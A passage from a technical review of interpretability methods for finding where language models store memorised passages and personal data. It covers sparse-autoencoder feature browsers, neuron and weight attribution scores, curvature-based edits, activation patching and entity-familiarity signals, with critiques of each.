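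The snippets come from a small sample. For the layer 10 autoencoder, Neuronpedia ran 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens from a dataset of 627 billion (about one in 200,000). Even if a feature responded strongly only to the opening of *1984*, its page would probably contain no line of the novel, and the explanation would describe whatever text activated it weakly. Entering the memorised passage and inspecting the active features therefore makes more sense than searching the explanations for its title.

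The browser also omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The better autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' study captured about 85% of the variance in the activations. Details specific to one passage could easily be in the remaining 15%.

### How the maps mislead

If a researcher gives LLM-MRI 500 paragraphs that a model has memorised and 500 that it hasn't, the two groups may end up in different cells because they differ in period, length or how predictable the next token is, rather than because one was memorised. A badly chosen comparison text creates the same problem. The published examples also have this weakness, since true news articles might share a news agency's house style, and medical students with better marks might write longer answers.

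The projection can also create patterns that are not in the original data. UMAP tends to draw compact clusters with gaps between them, even where the points form a continuous cloud. The grid adds sharp boundaries, so two nearly identical documents on opposite sides of a line count as activating different regions.

Grid size also affects how many cells look specific to memorised text by chance. With 1,000 documents, a 10 by 10 grid has an average of ten documents per cell. If the labels are evenly split and unrelated to position, a cell with ten documents will contain only one label about once in 500 cases. A 20 by 20 grid averages 2.5 documents per cell, and a cell with three will contain only one label a quarter of the time. The finer map would therefore show dozens of cells that look specific to memorised text but are only chance results. Dropping weak edges from the graph involves a similar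 choice, as does listing the top four neurons rather than the top forty.

None of these problems would be visible in the picture. Even without them, the map would record only activity. The obvious next test is to switch something off, which is impossible for a grid cell and only partly possible for a feature.

### Checks with labels, documents and seeds

The check that needs the least computation is to shuffle the labels. The researcher chooses a measure of separation in advance, such as the share of documents whose cell contains mostly documents with the same label, then computes it for the real labels and for 999 random reassignments. If no reassignment scores as high as the real labels, p is 0.001, by the same formula as for comparison texts. UMAP doesn't use the labels in this procedure, so the map stays the same and the test takes seconds.

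Shuffling the labels at random doesn't address confounding. It breaks the link between label and length as well as the link between label and position, so a map that sorts documents by length will pass the test. It is better to pair each memorised paragraph with an unmemorised one of similar length, matched in the same ways as a comparison text, and swap labels only within pairs. Overlapping windows of the same passage should share a label in every shuffle, because they are nearly the same document and treating them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

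To avoid choosing cells by hindsight, the researcher fits the projection and selects the interesting cells using half of the documents, then checks whether the held-out half fall where expected from their labels. For a claim about memorised text in general, the held-out half should come from different books.

LLM-MRI has a related built-in test. According to its PyPI page, it trains two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the full activations and one from the reduced ones, and reports the difference between their scores on held-out documents. The difference measures how much information about the label the projection lost. If both classifiers do well because true articles are longer, the difference will be small but the map will still be misleading.

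UMAP starts from a partly random layout, so the researcher should also repeat the projection with several seeds. The clusters may rotate or change places between runs, so the researcher should check whether the same *documents* share a cell in most runs, rather than whether a particular cell, such as (3, 7), is lit every time. The package lets the user set the seed, but neither of the two papers on it reports a comparison across seeds or a test with shuffled labels.

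### What untrained networks reveal

A further check is to repeat the scan on a network with the same design but random weights. An untrained network like this has memorised nothing, so if its map also separates the two groups of documents, their wording alone can produce the separation. The abstracts on computer vision and digital libraries, for instance, would very likely separate in an untrained network because they use different vocabulary.

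In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each: the trained model, the model before training, and two versions with weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights. One of these two kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of its token vectors.

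Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. A language model was then given each explanation with text snippets in which some tokens were marked, and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. A good explanation score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

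An untrained network with random weights receives the same vector each time a given token appears, and passes on a transformed version of it. An autoencoder can find that version, and a language model can describe it correctly, for example as "the letters *activ*". Heap and colleagues found that most features in the random networks were of this kind, each active on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the explanation scores didn't reflect this difference. A feature that becomes active on "Dursley" might therefore exist in a network that has never been trained on the book. It would be evidence of memorisation only if it did something that an untrained network's features don't, such as affecting which words come next.

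The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, can be read as claiming more than the results support. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They also cite two earlier studies that found a difference between trained and random models, one on single-layer transformers and one on models trained on chess games. In their own experiments, the random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably worse than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

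Other measures do distinguish trained from random networks. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares three authors with the Heap paper, looks at computation instead of explanations, measuring how much each output feature of a block changes when each input feature changes slightly. In trained networks, each output depended strongly on only a few inputs. In re-randomised networks, the dependence was always spread much more widely. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for readable features directly in a model's own coordinates, without an autoencoder. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the paper's threshold. Untrained Mistral 7B had 11 that did, and a separate open-ended search of that model found one supposed feature, which grouped "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

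*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure, based on whether features recur. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, with many features appearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. When the researchers repeated the explanation test on a randomly initialised GPT-2, scores were again high, but the features did not recur across seeds. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder is therefore a poor candidate for the location of memorised content, however convincing its explanation. The researchers caution that unstable features aren't pure noise, because together they cover a similar part of the activation space in every run.

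Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder but left the language model unchanged. In one version, each direction dᵢ had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version scored 0.87 for explanations, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and the two scored about the same on a test that edits facts by changing features. These scores are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they appear, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, which seems the right interpretation.

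Their experiment with artificial data is more relevant to memorised passages. They generated vectors from 3,200 known directions, some far more frequent than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed the vectors fairly well, capturing about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A memorised paragraph appears very rarely, if at all, in an autoencoder's training text, so the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for it. If a feature browser shows nothing specific to the paragraph, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it.

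## Scoring neurons and weights for one passage

Scoring methods give a researcher the list of components needed to switch off part of a network, which a map of document positions doesn't provide. Most of these methods run the model on a memorised passage and score every neuron or weight by its contribution to producing the suffix.

The usual starting point is the loss on the suffix. With x for the prefix and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the suffix,

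L = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the suffix probability from the extraction test, divided by the number of tokens in the suffix. It is 0 if every correct token has a probability of 1, about 0.02 if each has a probability of 0.98, and about 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5. Removing a component that helps to produce the passage should raise the loss.

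### Five scores for a neuron

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compares five ways of scoring feed-forward neurons. It leaves out attention heads, following earlier work that treats feed-forward blocks as the network's memory. As before, neuron i adds the vector aᵢvᵢ to the output of its block.

The simplest score is the average size of that vector:

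score(i) = average over the suffix of |aᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖

One run of the model gives this score for every neuron. But like the maps in the previous section, the score measures only activity, so a highly active neuron scores high even if it is equally active on every text or pushes the model towards the wrong word.

A more direct method switches off one neuron at a time and records the change in loss:

score(i) = L without neuron i − L

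This method needs a separate run for each neuron, and Pythia 6.9B has 524,288 neurons. Each passage would have taken 8.5 hours on one graphics card, and the 500 passages in Chang and colleagues' test set nearly six months, so they did not test the method on that model.

Gradients are a cheaper substitute. The gradient of the correct token's probability with respect to an activation gives the effect of a tiny change in that activation. It can mislead about larger changes, because an activation may already be so high that a little more or less makes no difference. The method of integrated gradients therefore sets all the activations in one layer to zero, raises them to their real values in small steps, and averages the gradient along the way:

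score(i) = average over the suffix of aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

The vector a holds the layer's activations at one position, and P(αa) is the probability of the correct next token when the whole vector is multiplied by α. At each position, a layer's scores add up to roughly the correct token's probability with the activations in place minus its probability with all of them set to zero. One weakness is that the intermediate activations may be unlike any the network produces on real text. Chang and colleagues used 20 steps and found that up to 300 didn't help.

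The other two methods train a mask. Slimming multiplies each activation by a number mᵢ between 0 and 1. All the mᵢ start at 1, the model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the mask to minimise

L + λ × (sum of all mᵢ)

The penalty pushes every mᵢ towards zero, while the loss keeps mᵢ higher for neurons needed for the passage. Each neuron's score is its final mᵢ. Many neurons end up with intermediate values such as 0.4, which makes it hard to predict the effect of switching them off completely.

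Hard Concrete makes the mask nearly all-or-nothing. Each neuron has a learned positive number mᵢ. At every training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + log mᵢ)/β), mask value = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A small β pushes s towards 0 or 1, and the stretching and clipping in the second formula turn values close to either into exactly 0 or 1. Training minimises L plus λ times the expected number of neurons with a mask value above zero, which is the sum of σ(log mᵢ − β log(0.1/1.1)) over all neurons. Neuron i's score is σ(log mᵢ). Both kinds of mask are sensitive to settings such as λ and the learning rate, so a researcher has to tune these settings on other passages first.

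The next table lists the time Chang and colleagues measured for each method on one passage with Pythia 6.9B, and the number of activations each method changes at once.

| Score | Neurons changed together | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | none | 0.3 seconds |
| Removal one at a time | one | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | all in one layer | 43 minutes |
| Slimming | all | 12 seconds |
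| Hard Concrete | all | 1 minute |

When Chang and colleagues tested the methods by removal and on planted content, the two masks performed best and activation size generally performed worst.

All five methods give higher scores to neurons in the lower layers, so a single ranking of the whole network would include hardly any from the upper layers. Chang and colleagues therefore select the same percentage of neurons from each layer. Because this always selects neurons from every layer, finding them there isn't evidence that the passage is stored throughout the network.

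### Two neurons with the same job

Masks can find neurons that single-neuron scores miss, as an invented example shows. Suppose that neurons A and B, in different layers, can each supply the next words of a memorised passage alone. With both active, the loss is 0.02. Removing either one raises it to 0.03, but removing both raises it to 3. A third neuron, C, places commas in all kinds of text, and removing only C raises the loss to 0.10, more than removing only A or only B.

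Removing neurons one at a time gives A and B a score of 0.01 each and C a score of 0.08. A researcher who switched off C, the top-ranked neuron, would damage the model's punctuation and leave the passage intact. Integrated gradients do no better here, because the method leaves B fully active while it scales A's layer, and leaves A fully active while it scales B's. If A and B were in the same layer, the method would scale them together and could give each a share of the credit. Chang and colleagues think masks do better because the other methods assess each neuron individually, but integrated gradients do this only for neurons in different layers.

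A mask can turn everything down at once. Training can switch off either A or B, but switching off both would make the loss jump to 3, so at least one of them keeps a high score.

But the mask may well drop the other. Hard Concrete penalises each neuron it keeps, and the penalty for keeping a spare copy outweighs the benefit. The mask therefore keeps a small set of neurons that is *sufficient* for the passage, but switching that set off may leave a working copy elsewhere. The set also includes C, because the formula doesn't favour neurons that are specific to this passage.

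Reversing the aim would solve the problem of copies. A mask trained to *destroy* the passage by switching off as few neurons as possible would have to include both A and B. However, if the mask also covered attention heads, and a single head carried the information that activates both A and B, switching off that head would destroy the passage with fewer components, so the mask would select the head and miss A and B, where the passage is stored.

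### Gradients across a whole network

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) included attention heads in their scan of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers. They took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from its training data. The model had memorised 442 of them by the greedy extraction test. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which the model got at most ten tokens right before its first error. The memorised examples in the paper include newsletter sign-up forms, a Major League Baseball trademark notice and web page code, so the results may not carry over to novels.

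The scan computes the gradient of the suffix loss with respect to every weight. Each head has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) and each feed-forward block has two, which makes 50 components per layer and 600 in all. A component's score is its largest absolute gradient:

score(component) = maximum of |∂L/∂w| over all its weights w

Stoehr and colleagues averaged these scores over 50 memorised paragraphs and, separately, over 50 unmemorised ones. They drew each set of averages as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each type of component.

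A high score means that the loss is sensitive to tiny changes in at least one of the component's weights. It doesn't measure the effect of removing the component. In the invented example, weakening A slightly would hardly change the loss because B compensates, so this scan could miss both neurons too. The score is also a maximum, so it depends on a single weight, however many others the component has.

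The paper is inconsistent about the main pattern. The abstract, text and conclusion associate memorised paragraphs with more gradient in the lower layers, but the heat map's caption associates them with *lower* absolute gradients there. A supplementary figure compares paragraphs by how much of them the model reproduces. According to its caption, memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients overall, but their gradients tend to be higher in the lower layers. The smaller total makes sense because the model already predicts these paragraphs well. The most likely reading is therefore that a larger *share* of the gradient falls in the lower layers, even if the absolute values there are smaller than for unmemorised paragraphs.

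One component, the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1, stood out. Both numbers count from zero, so this is the third head in the second layer. Its high score is more striking because the matrix is small. A feed-forward matrix in this model has 48 times as many weights, which gives it many more chances of a large maximum.

Stoehr and colleagues measured the head's attention to each token of the prefix when the model starts on the suffix. The head attended mainly to words like "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended to punctuation and common words. The researchers then ranked the tokens within each paragraph by their frequency in the corpus and added up the head's attention at each rank. These totals had a correlation of −0.97 with frequency, though individual tokens will fit the pattern less closely. The calculation also included unmemorised paragraphs,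 which suggests that the head attends to rare words in any text.

Rare words also matter for recall. The researchers replaced one token of a prefix at a time with a random token and let the model continue the text. In one newsletter form, changing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, cut the number of correct tokens before the first error by 45. On average, though, memorised continuations were harder to disrupt than unmemorised ones.

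This way of counting can exaggerate the damage. In another newsletter form, the altered prefix made the model write "03" instead of "three actions", but it then reproduced the next few sentences word for word. The count drops to zero because the error came at the first token, even though the model still reproduced most of the text.

Stoehr and colleagues suggest the model might combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the stored paragraph. If so, head 2 would be part of the lookup, and the wording could be stored elsewhere.

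They also tested whether the scan had found weights that matter, by retraining the model to forget. The training objective, which they minimised, was

−L(memorised paragraph) + D

where D measures how far the model's predictions on unmemorised paragraphs have moved from the original ones. They computed the gradient of this objective, selected the 0.1% of weights where it was largest, and changed only those for ten training steps. This removed more of the memorised text than retraining all the weights, and did less damage to the unmemorised paragraphs. Retraining a random 0.1% had nowhere near the desired effect. Replacing a memorised continuation with a different one was harder than removing it, and even removal made some difference to the other paragraphs.

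A random 0.1% of weights is a weak comparison. Weights with large gradients are by definition those where a small step changes the loss fastest, so retraining them should work better than retraining random weights, whether or not they store anything. The researchers' description suggests that they selected the weights before the first step. If so, the unmemorised paragraphs didn't make the selection more specific, because the predictions hadn't changed yet and D and its gradient were both zero. Retraining weights that have equally large gradients on other text would be a more informative comparison.

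*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the Pythia models, uses the training history to score weights. At each saved checkpoint, the researchers simulate a training step on a batch that includes the passage. They then take the part of each weight's change that is due to the passage and multiply it by the gradient of the passage's loss. The product estimates how much that change lowered the loss, and a weight's score is the sum of these estimates over the checkpoints. The method requires published checkpoints, which few developers provide.

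By this measure, most learning of memorised passages took place in the lower layers and in feed-forward blocks. But when Eichin and colleagues ranked individual weights, most of the top ones were in attention blocks. They excluded the token vectors because removing the top-ranked weights there broke the model in general. Setting a tiny fraction of the weights to zero stopped the recitation with little effect on comparison text. In models of up to a billion parameters, changing a single attention head was enough.

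Eichin and colleagues conclude that they have found where the memories are stored. An attention head that dozens of unrelated passages depend on seems more likely to be part of a shared route for retrieving them, particularly since, by their own measure, most of the learning is in feed-forward blocks.

### Neurons tied to personal data

Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DEPN, which uses integrated gradients to find "privacy neurons" that contribute to the output of personal details. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, instead trained a Hard Concrete mask that switches neurons off. Training alternated between making the personal details less likely and keeping the model's predictions on the rest of the text accurate, with a penalty on the number of neurons switched off. The mask covered attention components as well as feed-forward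 neurons.

The experiments used two GPT-Neo models, with emails from the energy company Enron and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights as data. The selected neurons were spread almost evenly over the layers and were most common in the feed-forward blocks. On the court data, the model almost entirely stopped reproducing personal details once the mask had switched off about 3.5% of neurons, but its accuracy on other text began to fall once more than 2% were off. At a setting that balanced these two effects, the larger model's accuracy on personal details in the judgments fell from 63.3% to 20.0%, and its accuracy on other text fell from 80.0% to 74.7%.

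Chen and colleagues also compared the neurons selected for different kinds of detail. Two sets of dates shared most of their neurons, while dates and names shared fewer. The researchers describe this as specificity, but the neurons are specific to a category of detail. If different dates depend on the same neurons, the mask probably covers those the model uses to write dates in court judgments, rather than those that store any particular date. In one of their examples, the masked model still described an event from a judgment but wrote "the" where a person's name belonged.

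Later methods use more careful comparisons. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) separates neurons that score highly in every language from those that score highly in only one. *Neural Gate* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, pairs each question about private information with a harmless question that differs by one word.

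In October 2026, Shaaban and Elmahallawy, in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, proposed comparing two models. One is a model that an organisation has fine-tuned on its private records. The other starts from the same base model and trains on the same records, with invented values or blanks in place of the personal details. For each leaked record, the researchers take the private model's vector at the last token, h, and the reference model's vector for a version with placeholders such as "[FIRSTNAME]", r. The distance between them is

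d = 1 − cos(h, r)

Integrated gradients then divide this distance among the private model's neurons. The researchers do this once with the original record as input, which gives neuron i a contribution Cᵢ, and once with the placeholder version, which gives Cᵢ′. The score is

score(i) = (Cᵢ − Cᵢ′) / (|Cᵢ| + |Cᵢ′| + ε)

where ε is the median of |Cᵢ| + |Cᵢ′| over all neurons for that record. Adding it keeps neurons with negligible contributions from getting high scores. The score counts only if Cᵢ and the difference are both positive. The division stops a few very active neurons from dominating the ranking. Finally, the method switches off the neurons that score near the top for the most records.

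Across five models and three datasets, switching off 1.6% of neurons made an attacker up to 7.4 times less successful at guessing a masked detail. The share of details an attacker could extract from generated text fell by a factor of up to 13.9. Perplexity on unseen text stayed within 16% of its original value for most models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. DEPN reduced leakage further but raised perplexity at least 26-fold, which would leave a model close to useless.

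Using a reference model improves on analysing the leaking model alone, but a neuron that responds to *any* first name could still score highly, because the original record contains the person's name and the other version contains a placeholder. Shaaban and Elmahallawy already generate records with invented names to train the reference model, and using those as the comparison input would help to rule this out. The method also favours neurons that recur across many records over those specific to one, so it suits an organisation that wants fewer leaks overall better than a person who wants one address deleted.

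### Scanning without a target passage

The methods described so far need examples of the content to search for. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts the directions in which a network's weights can change by how sharply the loss curves along them. Even a small movement in a high-curvature direction raises the loss steeply.

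For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature because a slight change along them ruins exact recall. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. Another has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and 0 for the rest, so its average is only 0.1. Averaged over a large amount of text, the directions involved in memorisation should therefore have lower curvature than those that many texts share.

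Computing the curvature of a large model exactly is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). They run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. For each weight matrix W, they record the vectors a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, then compute

A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ

Write vⱼ and μⱼ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A, and uᵢ and λᵢ for those of G. The matrix W is then a sum of simple components:

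W = sum over i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature, which together account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied it to two of the feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The scan uses no examples of memorised text, but the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit. These layers are in the upper part of the network, whereas Stoehr and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues found stronger signs of memorisation in the lower layers. The studies used different models and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but none supports a general rule about where to look.

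The next table compares the edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet uses known memorised passages to train a mask over individual weights. SVD (singular value decomposition) removes the smallest components of a weight matrix without using the loss. Recitation figures are the share of memorised texts that the model still reproduced exactly.

| Edit to OLMo 2 7B | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
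|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet had been trained on passages like those in the first column but not on the quotations, and it removed far fewer of the quotations. The curvature edit and SVD did well on both, so these results are only weak evidence that curvature is what separates memorised text from the rest. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations in a smaller model, where 27.7% survived, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

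It also did better in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels on 10% of the images, which the classifier could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9% for SVD.

Researchers can also measure curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights, but this doesn't show where in the network the memorised content is stored. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this measure to image generators. When the curvature for training images diverges from the curvature for new images, the model is starting to memorise, although the measure can't show how often the model has copied a particular image.

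Low-curvature components of the weights contain more than memorised text. After the edit, OLMo 2 7B kept 95–106% of its original performance on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised such sums, or that exact calculation may depend on weight directions that few other tasks use.

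The model's accuracy fell most on rarer facts. It hardly changed for naming a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive. The scan therefore seems to separate widely used directions from rarely used ones, and verbatim text is only one of the things that depend on the rarely used directions. The scan can't attribute a low-curvature component to a particular book or person. Each component also generally involves every weight in its matrix, so it can't be traced to a small group of neurons.

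## Tracing how a passage or a name is retrieved

An attribution score measures how much a component matters to a passage but not what the component does, so an attention head that retrieves a name can get the same score as a neuron that supplies the next word. Tracing methods try to distinguish these roles by following information through the network. They copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes. Researchers first applied these methods to single facts, often about named people or places, and later to whole passages.

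### Patching one activation

Take the prompt "Serena Williams plays the sport of", which a language model should complete with "tennis". Activation patching takes three runs. (The probabilities in this example are invented.)

In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and saves the vector at every position after every layer. "Tennis" gets a probability of 0.90.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Serena" and "Williams" before the first layer. The rest of the prompt still indicates that the answer is a sport, so the model will probably name one, but the noise has removed most of the information that made "tennis" likely. The probability of "tennis" falls to 0.10.

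The third run starts from the same corrupted vectors. At one position and layer, say at "Williams" after layer 15, the researcher overwrites the vector with the one from the clean run and lets the later layers carry on from there. The probability rises to 0.50. Two differences describe the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40

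Restoring this one vector recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. The researcher repeats the third run for every position and layer and plots the indirect effects as a map. If restoring the vector at "plays" leaves the probability at 0.10, that vector carries no information that helps identify the player's sport.

A second prompt can replace the noise. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". It copies an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For a prompt about Serena Williams's sport, the second prompt could be about Tiger Woods's. The wording is otherwise the same, so an activation that carries only the grammar is much the same in both runs, and copying it changes little. The second prompt therefore works like a comparison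 text, but the choice of prompt also limits what patching can find. If it named another tennis player, the answer would be "tennis" in both runs and the map would be blank.

Patching also works in the other direction, by copying corrupted activations into the clean run. This tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer, whereas restoring a clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back. The two tests can give different results. In the earlier example of two neurons that can each supply the next words of a passage, corrupting either one would have almost no effect, because the other would still supply the words. But a corrupted prompt disables both, so restoring either one would bring the words back, and the map would show both neurons.

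Activation patching has several other names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list these names and warn that both applying the technique and interpreting the results involve many subtleties.

### What causal tracing of facts located

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known use of the three runs in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced 1,000 facts, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle, in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of these points.

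Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects. Meng and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the model's answer is computed from them. The new finding was the effect at the name, many layers earlier. The effects at different places don't add up to the total effect, because the same information passes through many vectors.

Next, they restored the output of one type of block at a time. At the last token of the name, the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention blocks only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

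Meng and colleagues also tested what the feed-forward blocks were doing. They restored a vector at the name but froze the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values, so the blocks could not respond to the restored vector. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring one from a higher layer worked almost as well as before. When they froze the attention blocks instead, they did not see this difference between lower and higher layers. This suggests that the lower vectors mainly identify the subject and that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add what the model has learned about it.

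Meng and colleagues therefore propose that these blocks retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention heads in the upper layers copy them to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, the map shows where GPT-2 XL usually retrieves facts, but a particular fact could be stored in any of a dozen or more blocks.

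Meng et al. (2022) don't treat a trace as proof that the model stores a fact at the traced location. To test whether it does, they changed the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Whether tracing predicts where such an edit works is a separate question.

### Signals that a name is familiar

To recall anything about a person, a model needs some internal response to the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this response among the sparse autoencoder features of Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked the models about each one. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

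For each feature, they computed

s = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They then excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens and ranked the rest by their lowest score across the four types of entity. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine". Another, found by reversing the signs in s, was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

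To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's question:

new activation = old activation + α × d

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined to answer some of them without any intervention. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of them, and adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly fewer. With the known-entity direction, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. They also edited every weight matrix that writes to the vector passed between layers, so that none could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

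The added vector was about twice as long as a typical activation, which is a large intervention. Adding ten random features at the same strength was the control for this. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also found how the signal affects recall. Certain heads in the upper layers carry a person's attributes from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

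The signal is therefore part of how the model retrieves information. It helps determine whether later heads read from the name, but it is very unlikely to store anything about a particular person, because the same direction responds to athletes, films and songs. Using it to make a model decline questions about someone would not remove whatever the weights encode about that person.

Later studies found similar signals in other models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer unless features for known entities suppress it. But a model can have the signal without acting on it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined Bielik, a family of Polish models whose activations separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. The models still refused only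 twice in 2,520 answers. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B consistently declined to answer about 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. The signal in Bielik also rated obscure and invented athletes about the same, so it tracks familiarity rather than whether a person exists.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) repeated the intervention on Gemma 4 12B. Pushing the activations at layer 30 towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known athletes. Pushing them in the opposite direction made it answer every question about unknown and invented athletes.

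Some features are specific to one entity. In its Sonnet model, Anthropic found features for the chemist Rosalind Franklin and for San Francisco, which respond to a name, a description or a picture. Such a feature would be more useful than a general one to someone tracing one person's data, though like any feature it doesn't show which weights hold the details.

### Which words of the opening control which later words

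To recite a passage, a model has to get dozens of tokens right in a row, whereas stating a fact takes only one or two. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, traced what each token in a recited passage depends on. They continued training Pythia models from a saved checkpoint in two ways. The control model was trained on more of the original data. The other model was trained on the same data with new passages inserted at intervals, taken from web pages too recent to be in Pythia's training data. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the new passages.

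The researchers then let the second model recite. At each step, they replaced the vector at one prefix position and one layer with the vector at the same place from a random text, and checked whether the next token changed. Write pₗ for the share of replacements at location l after which the model still produced the memorised token. The dependence of token t on the prefix is then

dₜ = 1 − (lowest pₗ over all locations l)

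The paper prints a maximum here, but its statement that the first token always scores 1 holds only for the minimum. A score of 1 means that the model can't produce the token without some particular vector in the prefix, while 0 means that it can still produce the token no matter which single vector is missing.

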